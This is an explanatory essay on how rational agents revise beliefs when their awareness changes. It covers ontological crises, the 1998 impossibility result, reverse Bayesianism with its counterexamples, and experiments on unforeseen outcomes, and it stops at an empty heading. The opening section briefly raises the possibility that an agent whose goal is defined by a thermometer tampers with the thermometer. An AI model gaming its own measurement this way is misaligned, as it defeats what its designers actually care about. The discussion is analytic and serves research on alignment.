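# Expansion, refinement and reconceptualization: three kinds of change in awareness

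## Models of choice and the possibilities they leave out

An artificial agent might aim to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, using a model of the world that defines temperature by how atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious how the agent should rank the states of the world, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

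Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call the states and objects in an agent's model of the world its ontology. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal refers to an old ontology and is no longer well defined in its new one. De Blanc takes a goal to be a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the ontology. Programmers can write such a rule by hand only for states they understand, but an agent that could never improve on its first ontology would not be very capable. They could instead state the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which the agent can go on using whatever theory it adopts. In the temperature case, the goal would be about the thermometer. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory and prefers to translate the old goal into the new ontology, because the designers care about the region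 itself and the agent might tamper with the thermometer.

People often discover, partway through a decision, that they had left something out or treated different cases as the same. The crisis is an extreme case of this. Economists and philosophers call such a discovery a change in awareness, and most of their models of it extend the standard theory of rational choice.

### A decision table

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* starts with a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or keep uprooting the cactus by hand.

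| | The moth would eat the pear | The moth would not eat the pear |
|---|---|---|
| **Release the moth** | Pear eradicated | Pear thriving, resources wasted |
| **Carry on as now** | Pear thriving | Pear thriving |

The columns are states, ways the world might be. The rows are acts, the options open to her, and each act yields an outcome in each state, which is what she ends up with. Her probabilities measure how confident she is in each state, and her utilities measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome there:

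EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose she gives the first state a probability of 0.75, and suppose for illustration that her utilities are 10 for eradicating the pear, 0 for a thriving pear and −2 for a thriving pear plus wasted resources. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7, against 0 for carrying on, so she should release it. (This version of the formula assumes that her choice makes no difference to the probabilities of the states.)

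An agent assigns probabilities to propositions as well as to single states. The usual requirement is that the propositions form a Boolean algebra, a set closed under "and", "or" and "not". If the agent has an opinion about A and B, it also has one about "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". The two states in the table generate an algebra of four propositions: that the moth would eat the pear, that it would not, that one or the other holds, and the contradiction that both do. A possibility space is the set of mutually exclusive possibilities an agent distinguishes at a given time. A space with n members generates 2ⁿ propositions.

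The probability axioms give the tautology, here "it would or it would not", a probability of 1. In such a model the tautology covers exactly the listed possibilities, so the agent is certain that one of them is true. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), research in abstract decision theory has offered no guidance on how to choose this list, the state space, and has treated the choice as entirely subjective.

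### Unawareness and uncertainty

The conservationist is uncertain about the moth, and the theory handles that well. In a fuller version of the example she also expects to hear whether a drought is coming. She gives drought a probability of 0.5, and thinks the moth would eat the pear with probability 0.6 in a drought and 0.9 otherwise. That makes four possibilities:

- drought, and the moth would eat the pear: 0.30
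- drought, and it would not: 0.20
- no drought, and the moth would eat the pear: 0.45
- no drought, and it would not: 0.05

If she learns that a drought is coming, she conditions on it. Her new probability for any proposition B is her old probability for B given what she has learned, P(B and drought) / P(drought). The probabilities of the last two possibilities drop to zero, and those of the first two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Releasing the moth now has an expected utility of 5.2 and is still the better act.

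Then she sees a moth land on a native plant and realizes that the moth might itself become a pest. None of the four possibilities is about native plants, and neither is anything she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". The formula requires a proposition to condition on, and her algebra contains none that fits. Conditioning redistributes probability among the listed possibilities but cannot add a new one.

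Before she saw the moth land, she was unaware rather than uncertain. Holliday (2024) explains in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* that an uncertain agent can conceive of a proposition but does not know whether it is true, whereas an unaware agent has no conception of it. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, gives the example of Iggy, whose tribe has long been cut off from other peoples and who has never had any way of thinking about kangaroos. It would be wrong to say that Iggy doubts that kangaroos live as far north as the Cape York Peninsula, and just as odd to say that he suspends judgement, since people do that after considering a question.

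Unawareness also differs from giving a possibility probability zero. An agent that gives E probability zero gives "not E" probability one, so it has a definite view of both. In Holliday's model an agent is aware of E exactly when it is aware of "not E", so an agent unaware of E has no view of either. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, but an agent that has assigned one can still reconsider it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a study of agents learning which causal model of the world is correct, makes the same point about missing models. An agent that knew which models it had left out could shift a little probability to them. The agents in the study cannot do this because they know only that they are unaware of something, not which models they are missing.

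Probabilities must sum to one, so giving a new possibility any positive probability also means lowering the total probability of the old ones by the same amount. This requirement does not determine how to divide the reduction among them.

A gap in the list can mislead an agent even when his question is about something else. Holliday describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable. The firm is losing money and hiding it through a sophisticated kind of fraud that has never occurred to him. He is aware of the question of profitability, but if someone told him that such frauds exist, he might realise that his due diligence had not ruled one out, and he would become less confident that the firm is profitable.

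### The 1998 impossibility result

Representing the investor's gap in an ordinary state-space model, by marking at each state which propositions the agent is unaware of, is limited by a result in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998). The paper assumes that an agent unaware of E neither knows E nor knows that it does not know E, that such an agent is also unaware of being unaware of E, and that an agent never knows it is unaware of some specific E. Under these assumptions, an agent that knows the tautologies is never unaware of anything. If an agent knows whatever follows from any single thing it knows, then it can be unaware of something only if it knows nothing.

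The proof of the first part takes one line. Write K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) for those in which it is unaware of E, ¬ for "not" and Ω for the whole state space. Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose an agent is unaware of E. By the second assumption, the agent never knows that it is unaware of E, so the statement "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state. In a standard model, this makes the statement the same event as a tautology, so an agent that knows the tautologies knows it. But by the third assumption, the agent is unaware of being unaware of E, and by the first, it therefore does not know the statement. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of E.

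A "standard" model here meets two conditions. Every state is a real possibility that makes each proposition either true or false, and whether the agent knows a proposition depends only on the set of states in which that proposition is true. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the agent's own. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should be less complete than the analyst's.

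The theorem proves less than its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that it needs the three assumptions to hold at every state, even those that only represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a standard three-state model in which the assumptions hold at the state representing the actual situation, and the agent is unaware of something there. Holliday instead weakens the first assumption. He requires that an agent unaware of E not know that he does not know E, except where "the agent does not know E" is true in every state, which exempts the step the proof depends on. Elliott adds that the second assumption looks doubtful in models of belief, since a person can wrongly believe that he is unaware of something.

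Another response is to use more than one list of possibilities. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, obtained non-trivial unawareness from a generalized model that satisfies all the conditions on unawareness proposed up to then. As Steele and Stefánsson describe the published version, it has many separate spaces, some richer than others, and each possibility in a richer space corresponds to a single possibility in a poorer one. For one agent over time, Steele and Stefánsson adopt a simpler model in which the agent has one possibility space before the change and another after it, each with its own Boolean algebra and its own probabilities. The 1998 result does not rule this out, and studying awareness change then means studying how the two spaces relate.

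### Missing concepts and overlooked cases

The conservationist knew what moths and pests were but had not put the two together. The officials who had Iceland's first hydropower plant built in 1904 were worse placed, because few people had heard the idea that burning coal might warm the planet. Many writers treat these as different conditions. Fritz and Lederman distinguish between failing to attend to something and lacking the concepts to conceive of it. Their example of the first is the Scotland Yard inspector in the Sherlock Holmes story who misses the significance of the dog that did nothing in the night, but understands it once Holmes mentions it. Elliott finds four senses of "awareness" in the early literature and uses the word only for having the resources to entertain a thought.

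Steele and Stefánsson treat both a missing concept and a lapse of attention as limited awareness. They define an agent as aware of a possibility in a given decision if the agent could take it into account without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They study decision-making, and a possibility the agent does not consider has no influence on the choice, whatever the reason. They also doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two conditions.

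This policy hides a difference in what the agent can do about the gap. The inspector needed only a reminder, while no amount of reflection would have given Iggy the concept of a kangaroo. The policy still seems right for classifying changes in awareness, because the reason for a gap does not determine what kind of change will fill it. Global warming was a new idea, yet the officials of 1904 could have added it to their old table by splitting each outcome according to its effect on the climate, and they would have had no reason to drop "coal" or "hydropower".

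### Three ways for a possibility space to change

An agent can carry over more or less of its old beliefs and goals depending on how the old space of possibilities relates to the new one. Expansion adds possibilities that are incompatible with all the old ones. Refinement divides old possibilities into finer ones, as when the conservationist begins to distinguish a drought year from a normal one. After reconceptualization, some old possibilities are neither among the new ones nor unions of them. De Blanc's temperature agent is the usual candidate for an example of reconceptualization.

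*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) formalizes expansion for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent begins with an "aware domain", a subset of the states in its environment. When an action takes it to a state outside the domain, that state is added. The agent's set of actions stays the same, and the domain never shrinks, so the old utilities still have states to apply to. The agent has to value the new state and assign it a probability. One well-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios among the old probabilities fixed.

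Refinement requires more judgement about values. The conservationist gave "pear eradicated" a utility of 10. Suppose she now separates eradication that spares the native plants from eradication in which the moth goes on to eat them. She can still ask how probable the old outcome is, because it is the union of the two new ones, but she can hardly give both of them a utility of 10.

After a reconceptualization, an agent may not be able to carry over its old probabilities and utilities directly. Some may belong to possibilities with no exact counterpart in the new space, and the agent then needs a way to translate between the old space and the new one before it can use them.

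## Expansion and refinement: adding possibilities and dividing them

Expansion and refinement both leave an agent with more possibilities than before, and a single decision can involve both. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate them with a tenant who is wondering whether to buy an apartment. She has heard that her rent may go up, and her main concern is to make ends meet. At first she distinguishes four possibilities, each of which combines an act with a state:

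- she keeps renting, and the rent goes up
- she keeps renting, and the rent stays the same or falls
- she buys, and the rent on her old apartment goes up
- she buys, and the rent on her old apartment stays the same or falls

Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell, which would leave her without a home if she had not bought one. None of the four possibilities covers a sale, because in all of them the apartment is still available to rent. She adds two more, one for each act, which makes this change an expansion.

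Before she decides, she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates. That matters to her only if she buys, so she divides each of the three possibilities in which she buys according to whether rates go up. This is a refinement. Everything on the new list was already covered by the old one, only less finely. She now has nine possibilities:

| | Rent goes up | Rent stays the same or falls | Landlord sells |
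|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep renting** | one possibility | one possibility | one possibility |
| **Buy** | two: interest rates rise, or do not | two: interest rates rise, or do not | two: interest rates rise, or do not |

### Longer possibilities, or only more of them

To define the two changes exactly, Steele and Stefánsson build each possibility out of basic propositions, which are statements that contain no "and", "or" or "not". The tenant's basic propositions are "Rent", "Buy", "Rent higher" and "Rent same or lower". In each possibility, every basic proposition is either true or false, and the agent discards combinations she regards as inconsistent, such as those in which she both rents and buys. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions that are true in it. Each of the tenant's four original possibilities has length two.

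Awareness grows when the agent adds basic propositions to her stock. The growth is pure expansion if the number of possibilities rises and none of them becomes longer. It is pure refinement if the number rises and at least some of the new possibilities are longer than the old ones. "Sold" cannot be true together with "Rent higher" or "Rent same or lower", so "Buy and sold" again has a length of two. "Interest higher" can be true alongside any of the three, so "Buy, rent higher and interest higher" has a length of three. Put loosely, the tenant expanded her list by finding another answer to a question she was already asking, what will happen to the apartment, and refined it by also asking whether interest will be higher.

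She might also have thought of the sale and the interest rate at the same moment and gone straight from four possibilities to nine. Steele and Stefánsson call this a mixture of expansion and refinement, but their definitions, read literally, make it a pure refinement, because the number of possibilities has risen and some have become longer. Their book adds that in a pure refinement the old and new lists share no possibilities. That does not fit their own example either, because the interest-rate step does not change the three possibilities in which the tenant keeps renting. The definition in their article *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* omits this condition, and the article explicitly allows a refinement to divide only some of the old possibilities.

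Matching each new possibility with the old one it falls under, if there is one, makes the mixed case easier to recognise. The list has expanded if some new possibility falls under no old one, and it has been refined if two or more new possibilities fall under the same old one. Thinking of the sale first only adds two unmatched possibilities to the tenant's list, and thinking of the interest rate afterwards only divides three possibilities. The direct change from four possibilities to nine adds three unmatched ones (those with a sale) and also divides two old ones (buying with a higher rent, and buying with the same or a lower rent).

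### States as functions from acts to consequences

The tenant simply thought of her new possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper that appeared in its journal version in 2013, instead derive the list of states from what the agent thinks she can do and what she thinks might come of it. A state, in their construction, is a function that assigns a consequence to every act. Once the agent knows which function is the true one, she knows what each of her acts would lead to, and no uncertainty remains. If F is the set of acts and C the set of consequences, the number of conceivable states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts. Two acts and two consequences give four:

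| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
| **f₂** | c₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₂ |

Suppose the agent discovers a third consequence, c₃. There are now 3² = 9 states, the original four and five new ones in which at least one act leads to c₃. If she instead discovers a third act, f₃, each of the original four states splits in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. For example, s₁, in which f₁ and f₂ both lead to c₁, becomes two states, one in which f₃ also leads to c₁ and one in which f₃ leads to c₂.

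So a new consequence expands the space and a new act refines it. This matches the length test, since a state is a list with one entry per act, and only a new act makes the list longer. Karni and Vierø's examples of new consequences are the continent that Columbus could not have included among the possible results of his voyage, and syphilis, which Europeans did not know as a possible result of sex until after that voyage. Their examples of new acts include the first artificial nuclear chain reaction and the invention of option trading. In both cases, people found a new way to bring about results they already knew were possible, such as electricity, explosions, and financial gains and losses.

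Karni and Vierø also consider the discovery of a link between a familiar act and a familiar consequence. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. In the model, an agent who has not yet discovered such a link lists the relevant states but gives them zero probability. If she is sure that f₂ cannot lead to c₂, only s₁ and s₂ have positive probability. Learning that it can gives s₃ and s₄ positive probability without lengthening the list, so the discovery is neither an expansion nor a refinement. But the doctors seem to have been unaware of the link rather than certain that there was none.

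The construction also captures only part of what the tenant did. Her thought about interest rates divided an outcome already on her list, "buy, with a higher rent", into two, and did not come from a new act. Karni and Vierø's three kinds of discovery are new acts, new consequences and new links, and none of them replaces an old consequence with two finer ones. This matters for goals as well as beliefs. Their model lets the agent keep her old utilities because she still ranks lotteries over the old consequences as before. Once the conservationist has divided "pear eradicated" in two, she has no guarantee that she can keep hers.

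### Keeping the ratios fixed

Karni and Vierø's rule for beliefs is reverse Bayesianism. In an expansion, any two old states s and t that had positive probability must keep the same ratio:

P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t)

Here P is the agent's probability before the change and P⁺ her probability after it. Suppose she gave two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a newly discovered state 0.10. The remaining 0.90 has to be divided between the old states in the ratio 3 to 2, so they receive 0.54 and 0.36. In general, if the new possibilities get a total of δ, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − δ. The name comes from the reverse calculation. If the agent later learned that the new state was not the true one, ordinary conditioning would return her to 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6 and 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4.

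Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that discovering new states does not affect an agent's preference between two acts if the acts have the same outcome in every new state. Suppose one bet pays a prize worth 2 units of utility if s is true, another pays a prize worth 3 if t is true, and both are worth 0 otherwise. If the agent gives s a probability of 0.6 and t a probability of 0.4, each bet has an expected utility of 1.2, so she is indifferent between them. She then discovers a new state, in which both bets pay nothing. By the assumption, she must still be indifferent, so 2 × P⁺(s) = 3 × P⁺(t), and the ratio of P⁺(s) to P⁺(t) is still 3 to 2.

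In a refinement the old state s no longer exists as a single state. It has become an event, E(s), made up of the finer states that fall under it, and the rule applies to these events:

P⁺(E(s)) / P⁺(E(t)) = P(s) / P(t)

The events cover the whole new space, so their probabilities add up to one, as those of the old states did. Since the ratios are also fixed, the probabilities cannot change. An agent who assigned 0.6 and 0.4 to two old states must assign the same probabilities to the corresponding events after any refinement, and she only has to decide how to divide each probability among the finer states.

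| | Expansion | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| **After (an example)** | 0.54 and 0.36, with 0.10 for the new state | 0.45 + 0.15 and 0.30 + 0.10 |
| **What the rule fixes** | the ratio of the old probabilities | the old probabilities themselves |
| **What it leaves open** | how much the new state gets | how each old probability divides |

Karni and Vierø's theory does not specify what probability an agent should assign to a new discovery. They do not regard this as a weakness, because standard Bayesian theory does not specify the agent's initial probabilities either.

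The rule can determine more of the new probabilities if the outcome of one act is assumed to be statistically independent of the outcome of any other, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) suppose in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. The refinement in the table meets this condition if the new act has a 0.75 chance of leading to c₁, since both 0.6 and 0.4 then divide in the ratio 3 to 1. They think the assumption is likely to hold between the risk that fracking contaminates groundwater and the risk that imported liquefied gas catches fire. It is unlikely to hold between the risks of contracting HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is.

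### A model in which dividing a possibility changes its probability

For refinement there is a rival account, in which the old probabilities do move. As Karni and Vierø describe it, Ahn and Ergin's 2010 model is about agents whose evaluation of an act depends on how someone describes the relevant events to them. A description is a partition, a way of dividing the state space into cells that do not overlap. The agent attaches a weight ν to every event, and her probability for a cell is its weight as a share of the total weight of the cells in the current partition:

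P(cell) = ν(cell) / (sum of ν over all cells in the partition)

The weights need not be additive, so the weights of two parts can add up to more or less than the weight of the whole. Suppose the conservationist gives "pear eradicated" a weight of 6 and "pear thriving" a weight of 4, so their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. She then divides eradication into a case in which the native plants survive, with a weight of 5, and a case in which the moth goes on to eat them, with a weight of 3. The total weight is now 12, so the probability of eradication rises to 8/12, or about 0.67, although she has learned nothing about whether the moth eats prickly pear. If the two parts had weighed 3 and 2, the probability would have dropped to 5/9, or about 0.56. It would have stayed at 0.6, as reverse Bayesianism requires, only if their weights had added up to 6.

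Ahn and Ergin's model covers only refinement. The underlying state space is given from the start, and the agent's awareness grows when she notices events in it that she had overlooked. New consequences cannot be added. The agent first divides the states and can then consider acts that treat the parts differently, whereas in Karni and Vierø's construction she first finds a new act, which divides the states.

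### A surprise party and a foreign film

Ahn and Ergin's agents change their probabilities because of how events are described, which may look like a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a reasonable agent can also violate reverse Bayesianism, and they give counterexamples for both expansion and refinement.

In their everyday example of expansion, a man's partner tells him that she will be working late. That evening he sees her go into his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, not just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then points out that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not thought of. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to warm friendship, than he did before.

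Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, but made-up ones help explain the change. Suppose he began with probabilities of 0.8 for an affair, 0.15 for warm friends and 0.05 for acquaintances. He now gives the party a probability of 0.5 and halves the other three to make room, so the affair falls to 0.4. But people who plan a birthday party together are probably warm friends, so the new possibility counts towards warm friendship, which rises to 0.075 + 0.5 = 0.575. He now thinks warm friendship is more likely than an affair, although he began by thinking an affair was more than five times as likely.

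How damaging this is depends on what the rule applies to. Steele and Stefánsson state it for basic propositions, such as "they are having an affair" and "they are warm friends", and in that form it plainly fails. Karni and Vierø state it for whole states. If the man's old states were "affair", "warm friends paying an ordinary visit" and "acquaintances on an errand", they now have probabilities of 0.4, 0.075 and 0.025, in exactly the old ratio of 16 to 3 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson consider a principle along these lines, which they call Awareness Rigidity. It requires the agent's probabilities, conditional on the truth lying somewhere in the old list, to stay as they were. They do not claim that a rational agent ever violates it in an expansion and leave the question open. (They illustrate the principle with special relativity rather than the party.)

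They think it fails for refinement too. Someone is deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She has considered whether tonight's film will be in French or German and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the difficulty of the language will also matter, because her French and German are poor. The cinema's owner is a simple-minded man who probably picks films with simple language, and she associates simple language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

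Suppose that she had given thriller and comedy 0.5 each. She now gives simple language a probability of 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a probability of 0.6 if the language is simple and 0.3 if it is difficult. (The numbers are again only illustrative.)

| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple language** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| **Difficult language** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

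The probability of a thriller has risen from 0.5 to 0.54, and its ratio to the probability of a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.17. Falling back on Awareness Rigidity does not help, because it would require the film-goer's probability for a thriller to stay at exactly 0.5. She has divided every possibility on her old list and added none outside it, so the truth is certain to lie within that list, and conditioning on that changes nothing.

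The two cases therefore break the rule in different ways. In the party case, the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, and its probability counts toward one of the old propositions. In the film case, the old probabilities shift without any new possibility being added, because the new distinction connects things the agent already believed. The film-goer violates Karni and Vierø's assumption about bets. She used to be indifferent between winning a prize if the film is a thriller and winning the same prize if it is a comedy, but now she prefers to bet on the thriller.

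### Defences of the rule

A defender could reply that the film-goer is only correcting careless reasoning, because if she knew what the owner was like, she should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, all along. Steele and Stefánsson accept that she already had most of what she needed for the inference. But she had not thought of language as one of the ways in which a film can be easy or difficult, and until she became aware of this she could not connect the owner's character with the genre. This seems right as long as failing to attend to something counts as being unaware of it, as it does for Steele and Stefánsson. Someone who reserved "unaware" for missing concepts would say that the film-goer was aware of difficulty from the beginning and had simply not thought about it.

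Another defence is that the propositions have changed. "They are having an affair" might express one proposition before the man hears about the party and a different one afterwards, in which case no single pair of propositions has changed its ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. It would also protect the rule but make it nearly useless, since the man wants to know what to believe about the affair, however he now describes it.

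The most interesting defence splits the episode into two steps. First the agent becomes aware of the new possibilities and revises her probabilities as reverse Bayesianism requires. Then she learns something in the ordinary way, which changes the ratios, but the rule does not cover this step because it involves no change in awareness. The film case fits this pattern. Suppose that when the film-goer first thinks of difficulty, she gives simple language a probability of 2/3. Her probability for thriller is then 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5, as before. Next she raises her probability for simple language to 0.8 and keeps the conditional probabilities at 0.6 and 0.3, a kind of update that philosophers call Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey. Her probability for thriller rises to 0.54.

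Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing in the story motivates the second step. The film-goer receives no evidence between thinking of difficulty and concluding that the film is probably simple, so the second step would be spontaneous learning, with no clear reason for it. In their article, the thought about the owner's character occurs to her along with the thought about difficulty, so a defender might treat it as something she has just learned. In their book, however, she has known what he is like all along.

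There is another reason to be wary of the two-step defence. Updates like the one from 2/3 to 0.8 can turn any set of probabilities into any other, provided that none of them is zero. If a defender may add a second step whenever the ratios change, reverse Bayesianism is compatible with every possible revision. The defender therefore needs some independent sign that the person has learned something. Sometimes there is one, as when a person draws a green ball from an urn that she thought held only red and blue ones. She discovers that green is possible and, by the same observation, that this ball is green. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models such changes as a growth in awareness combined with ordinary conditioning, and recovers reverse Bayesianism as the special case in which the conditioning step is trivial. This account works well for the green ball but does not obviously extend to a film-goer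 who has observed nothing new.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that reverse Bayesianism can also fail under refinement when an agent doubts her own probabilities. Suppose she considers more than one set of probabilities and acts on whichever she trusts most. She is 90 per cent confident in a set that gives a proposition p a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in a set that gives p a probability of 2/3. She then becomes aware of a second proposition, q, and has to divide the probabilities of p and "not p" according to whether q is true. Reverse Bayesianism does not specify how. If she sees ten equally good ways of dividing the first set and only one way of dividing the second, her 90 per cent confidence is spread over ten candidates at 9 per cent each, while the single refined version of the second set keeps its 10 per cent. She switches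 to that version, and her probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although she has revised every candidate by the rule.

The result depends heavily on the agent acting on a single favourite candidate. If she averaged over all the candidates, weighting each by her confidence in it, the probability of p would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper presents the procedure as both a generalisation and a criticism of reverse Bayesianism, and thinks it may work better than the standard rule for ideas that transform a person's outlook. He also expects reverse Bayesianism to be more useful in future than it has been so far, because it lets economists compare beliefs at different levels of awareness.

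### What people do with unforeseen outcomes

The counterexamples concern what an agent may reasonably do. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on what people actually do when they encounter something unforeseen.

In the first, 344 people at two German universities watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn containing 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190. The marks were amounts of prize money, and the participants did not know how many balls of each sort there were. They estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn that they had kept hidden, revealed that its 15 balls carried a new prize, worth either 15 or 375, and tipped them into the first urn. The participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes. The correct probabilities were 40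 and 60 per cent before the change, and 32, 48 and 20 per cent after it.

Ideally, the surprise would have come without warning and affected participants' pay at once, but Becker and colleagues thought this might amount to deception, so they split the two features between two conditions. In one, they told participants that the urn contained exactly two prizes and gave no hint of a change, but paid for the first round of answers according to the original urn. In the other, participants knew from the start that new balls might be added, and these affected payment immediately. The warning made little difference to what people expected. Across both conditions, 327 of the 344 participants gave first estimates that added up to exactly 100 per cent, leaving no room for any prize they had not seen.

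After the surprise, the average estimates for the two old prizes fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points as participants allowed for the new one. The average ratio between the old prizes hardly changed. Becker and colleagues found no significant change in three of the four treatments (two conditions, each with a high or a low new prize). The fourth showed a statistically significant shift, but its average size was close to zero. Individually, only about a fifth of the participants kept their ratio exactly constant, and most of the others moved it slightly in one direction or the other.

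The set-up favoured the rule because everyone could see that the old balls were still in the urn and that the experimenters had only added to them, so keeping the ratio fixed was the only correct answer. The new prize had no bearing on the relative numbers of the old balls, whereas a surprise party does bear on whether two people are warm friends. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) has since tested a less favourable case. It confirms that people keep to the rule when the new world contains elements of the old one, but finds that they eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one if a change of regime is possible.

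In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. Each urn held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours, and participants did not know in advance which colours or how many. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they had not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between familiar colours just before and just after a new one appeared. Two of the nine comparisons showed a significant change when tested individually, but none did after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that the ratios stayed constant is a little weaker than it looks, because participants could press a button to re-enter their previous estimate. When a third colour appeared in the last task, 78 of 173 participants kept the ratio of the first two exactly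 constant, but 44 of those 78 had not changed their estimate for either colour.

Both experiments add outcomes and so mainly test expansion. The marble experiment also gives some evidence about refinement, because participants had to give an estimate for "colours not yet seen", a catch-all for whatever they had not listed. When a green marble appeared, they split that estimate into one for green and one for the colours still unseen. Under the rule for refinement, the two new estimates should add up to the old one, but according to Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues' 2023 presentation of *Reverse Bayesianism*, they added up to significantly more. Psychologists call this unpacking, the tendency to give a possibility more probability after spelling out what it includes. This pattern is consistent with Ahn and Ergin's non-additive weights but violates Karni and Vierø's rule.

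However, some of the increase may be reasonable. Drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles, and a participant who had thought them unlikely should raise her estimate. It is also debatable whether she has refined her list or expanded it. If "colours not yet seen" was already one of her possibilities, the green marble led her to divide it; if it was only a blank on the form, she has added a colour she had never considered.

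## Whether expansion and refinement are two kinds or one

The question about the green marble comes up for every expansion. The tenant had not thought of a sale, but if her list had ended with "something else happens to the apartment", the thought of a sale would only have divided that entry. De Canson (2024) holds in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that a rational agent's list always has such an entry. If so, awareness grows only by refinement.

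Her example is a present that the recipient has not yet unwrapped. The recipient knows it is a book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. Her awareness might grow in three ways:

- It occurs to her that the book might be a hardback or a paperback, which gives her four possibilities. De Canson calls this orthogonal growth, because the new distinction is logically independent of the old one.
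- She realises that the poems might be in prose or in verse. This is internal growth, in which the new possibilities together make up a single old one.
- She realises that the book might be a collection of short stories. This is lateral growth, because the new possibility is incompatible with both of the old ones.

Philosophers generally model orthogonal and internal growth as refinement. Steele and Stefánsson call lateral growth "expansion", and philosophers disagree about whether it differs in kind from refinement.

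### The argument from awareness growth

De Canson is replying to an argument against orthodox Bayesianism. By this she means the view that a rational agent's probabilities obey the axioms, that she updates them by conditioning, and that the tautology stands for what is necessarily true, whatever she happens to have listed. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Orthodox Bayesianism must be able to represent lateral growth.
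2. To do that, it needs catch-all propositions.
3. We should reject any theory that needs catch-all propositions.
4. So we should reject orthodox Bayesianism.

The second premise follows from how orthodox Bayesians understand the tautology. What is necessarily true does not change when someone thinks of another kind of book, so the whole space must be the same before and after. Short stories must already have been in the part of it that novels and poems leave uncovered. A proposition that covers this part, such as "something other than what I have listed", is called a catch-all.

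Suppose the recipient gives "novel" a probability of 0.5, "poems" 0.3 and "other" 0.2. When she thinks of short stories, she splits "other" into "stories", with 0.15, and "something else still", with 0.05, and leaves the probabilities of "novel" and "poems" unchanged. If she had started without a catch-all, she would have given "novel" 0.625 and "poems" 0.375, and would now have to scale both down to make room for "stories". Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratio of novels to poems at 5 to 3 either way. If she had a catch-all, the rule also limits short stories to at most the 0.2 she had set aside, but without one it sets no such limit.

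De Canson rejects the third premise. She also thinks the critics misunderstand why orthodox Bayesians need catch-alls. The catch-all would be there even if the recipient's awareness never grew, whereas the critics assume it is there to leave room for later discoveries. The recipient has an opinion about "novel or poems", and in a Boolean algebra she must also have one about its negation. That negation is the catch-all, and it is a genuine possibility because a book could be neither.

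A Boolean algebra represents only the logical relations between propositions, so it gives "other" no special status. Like "other", "it will not rain" covers whatever the alternative leaves out, yet nobody finds it mysterious, perhaps because we can just as well say "it will be dry". De Canson concludes that an orthodox Bayesian cannot tell lateral growth from internal growth. In both, the agent learns to distinguish cases she used to lump together.

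### Whether "something else" can have a probability

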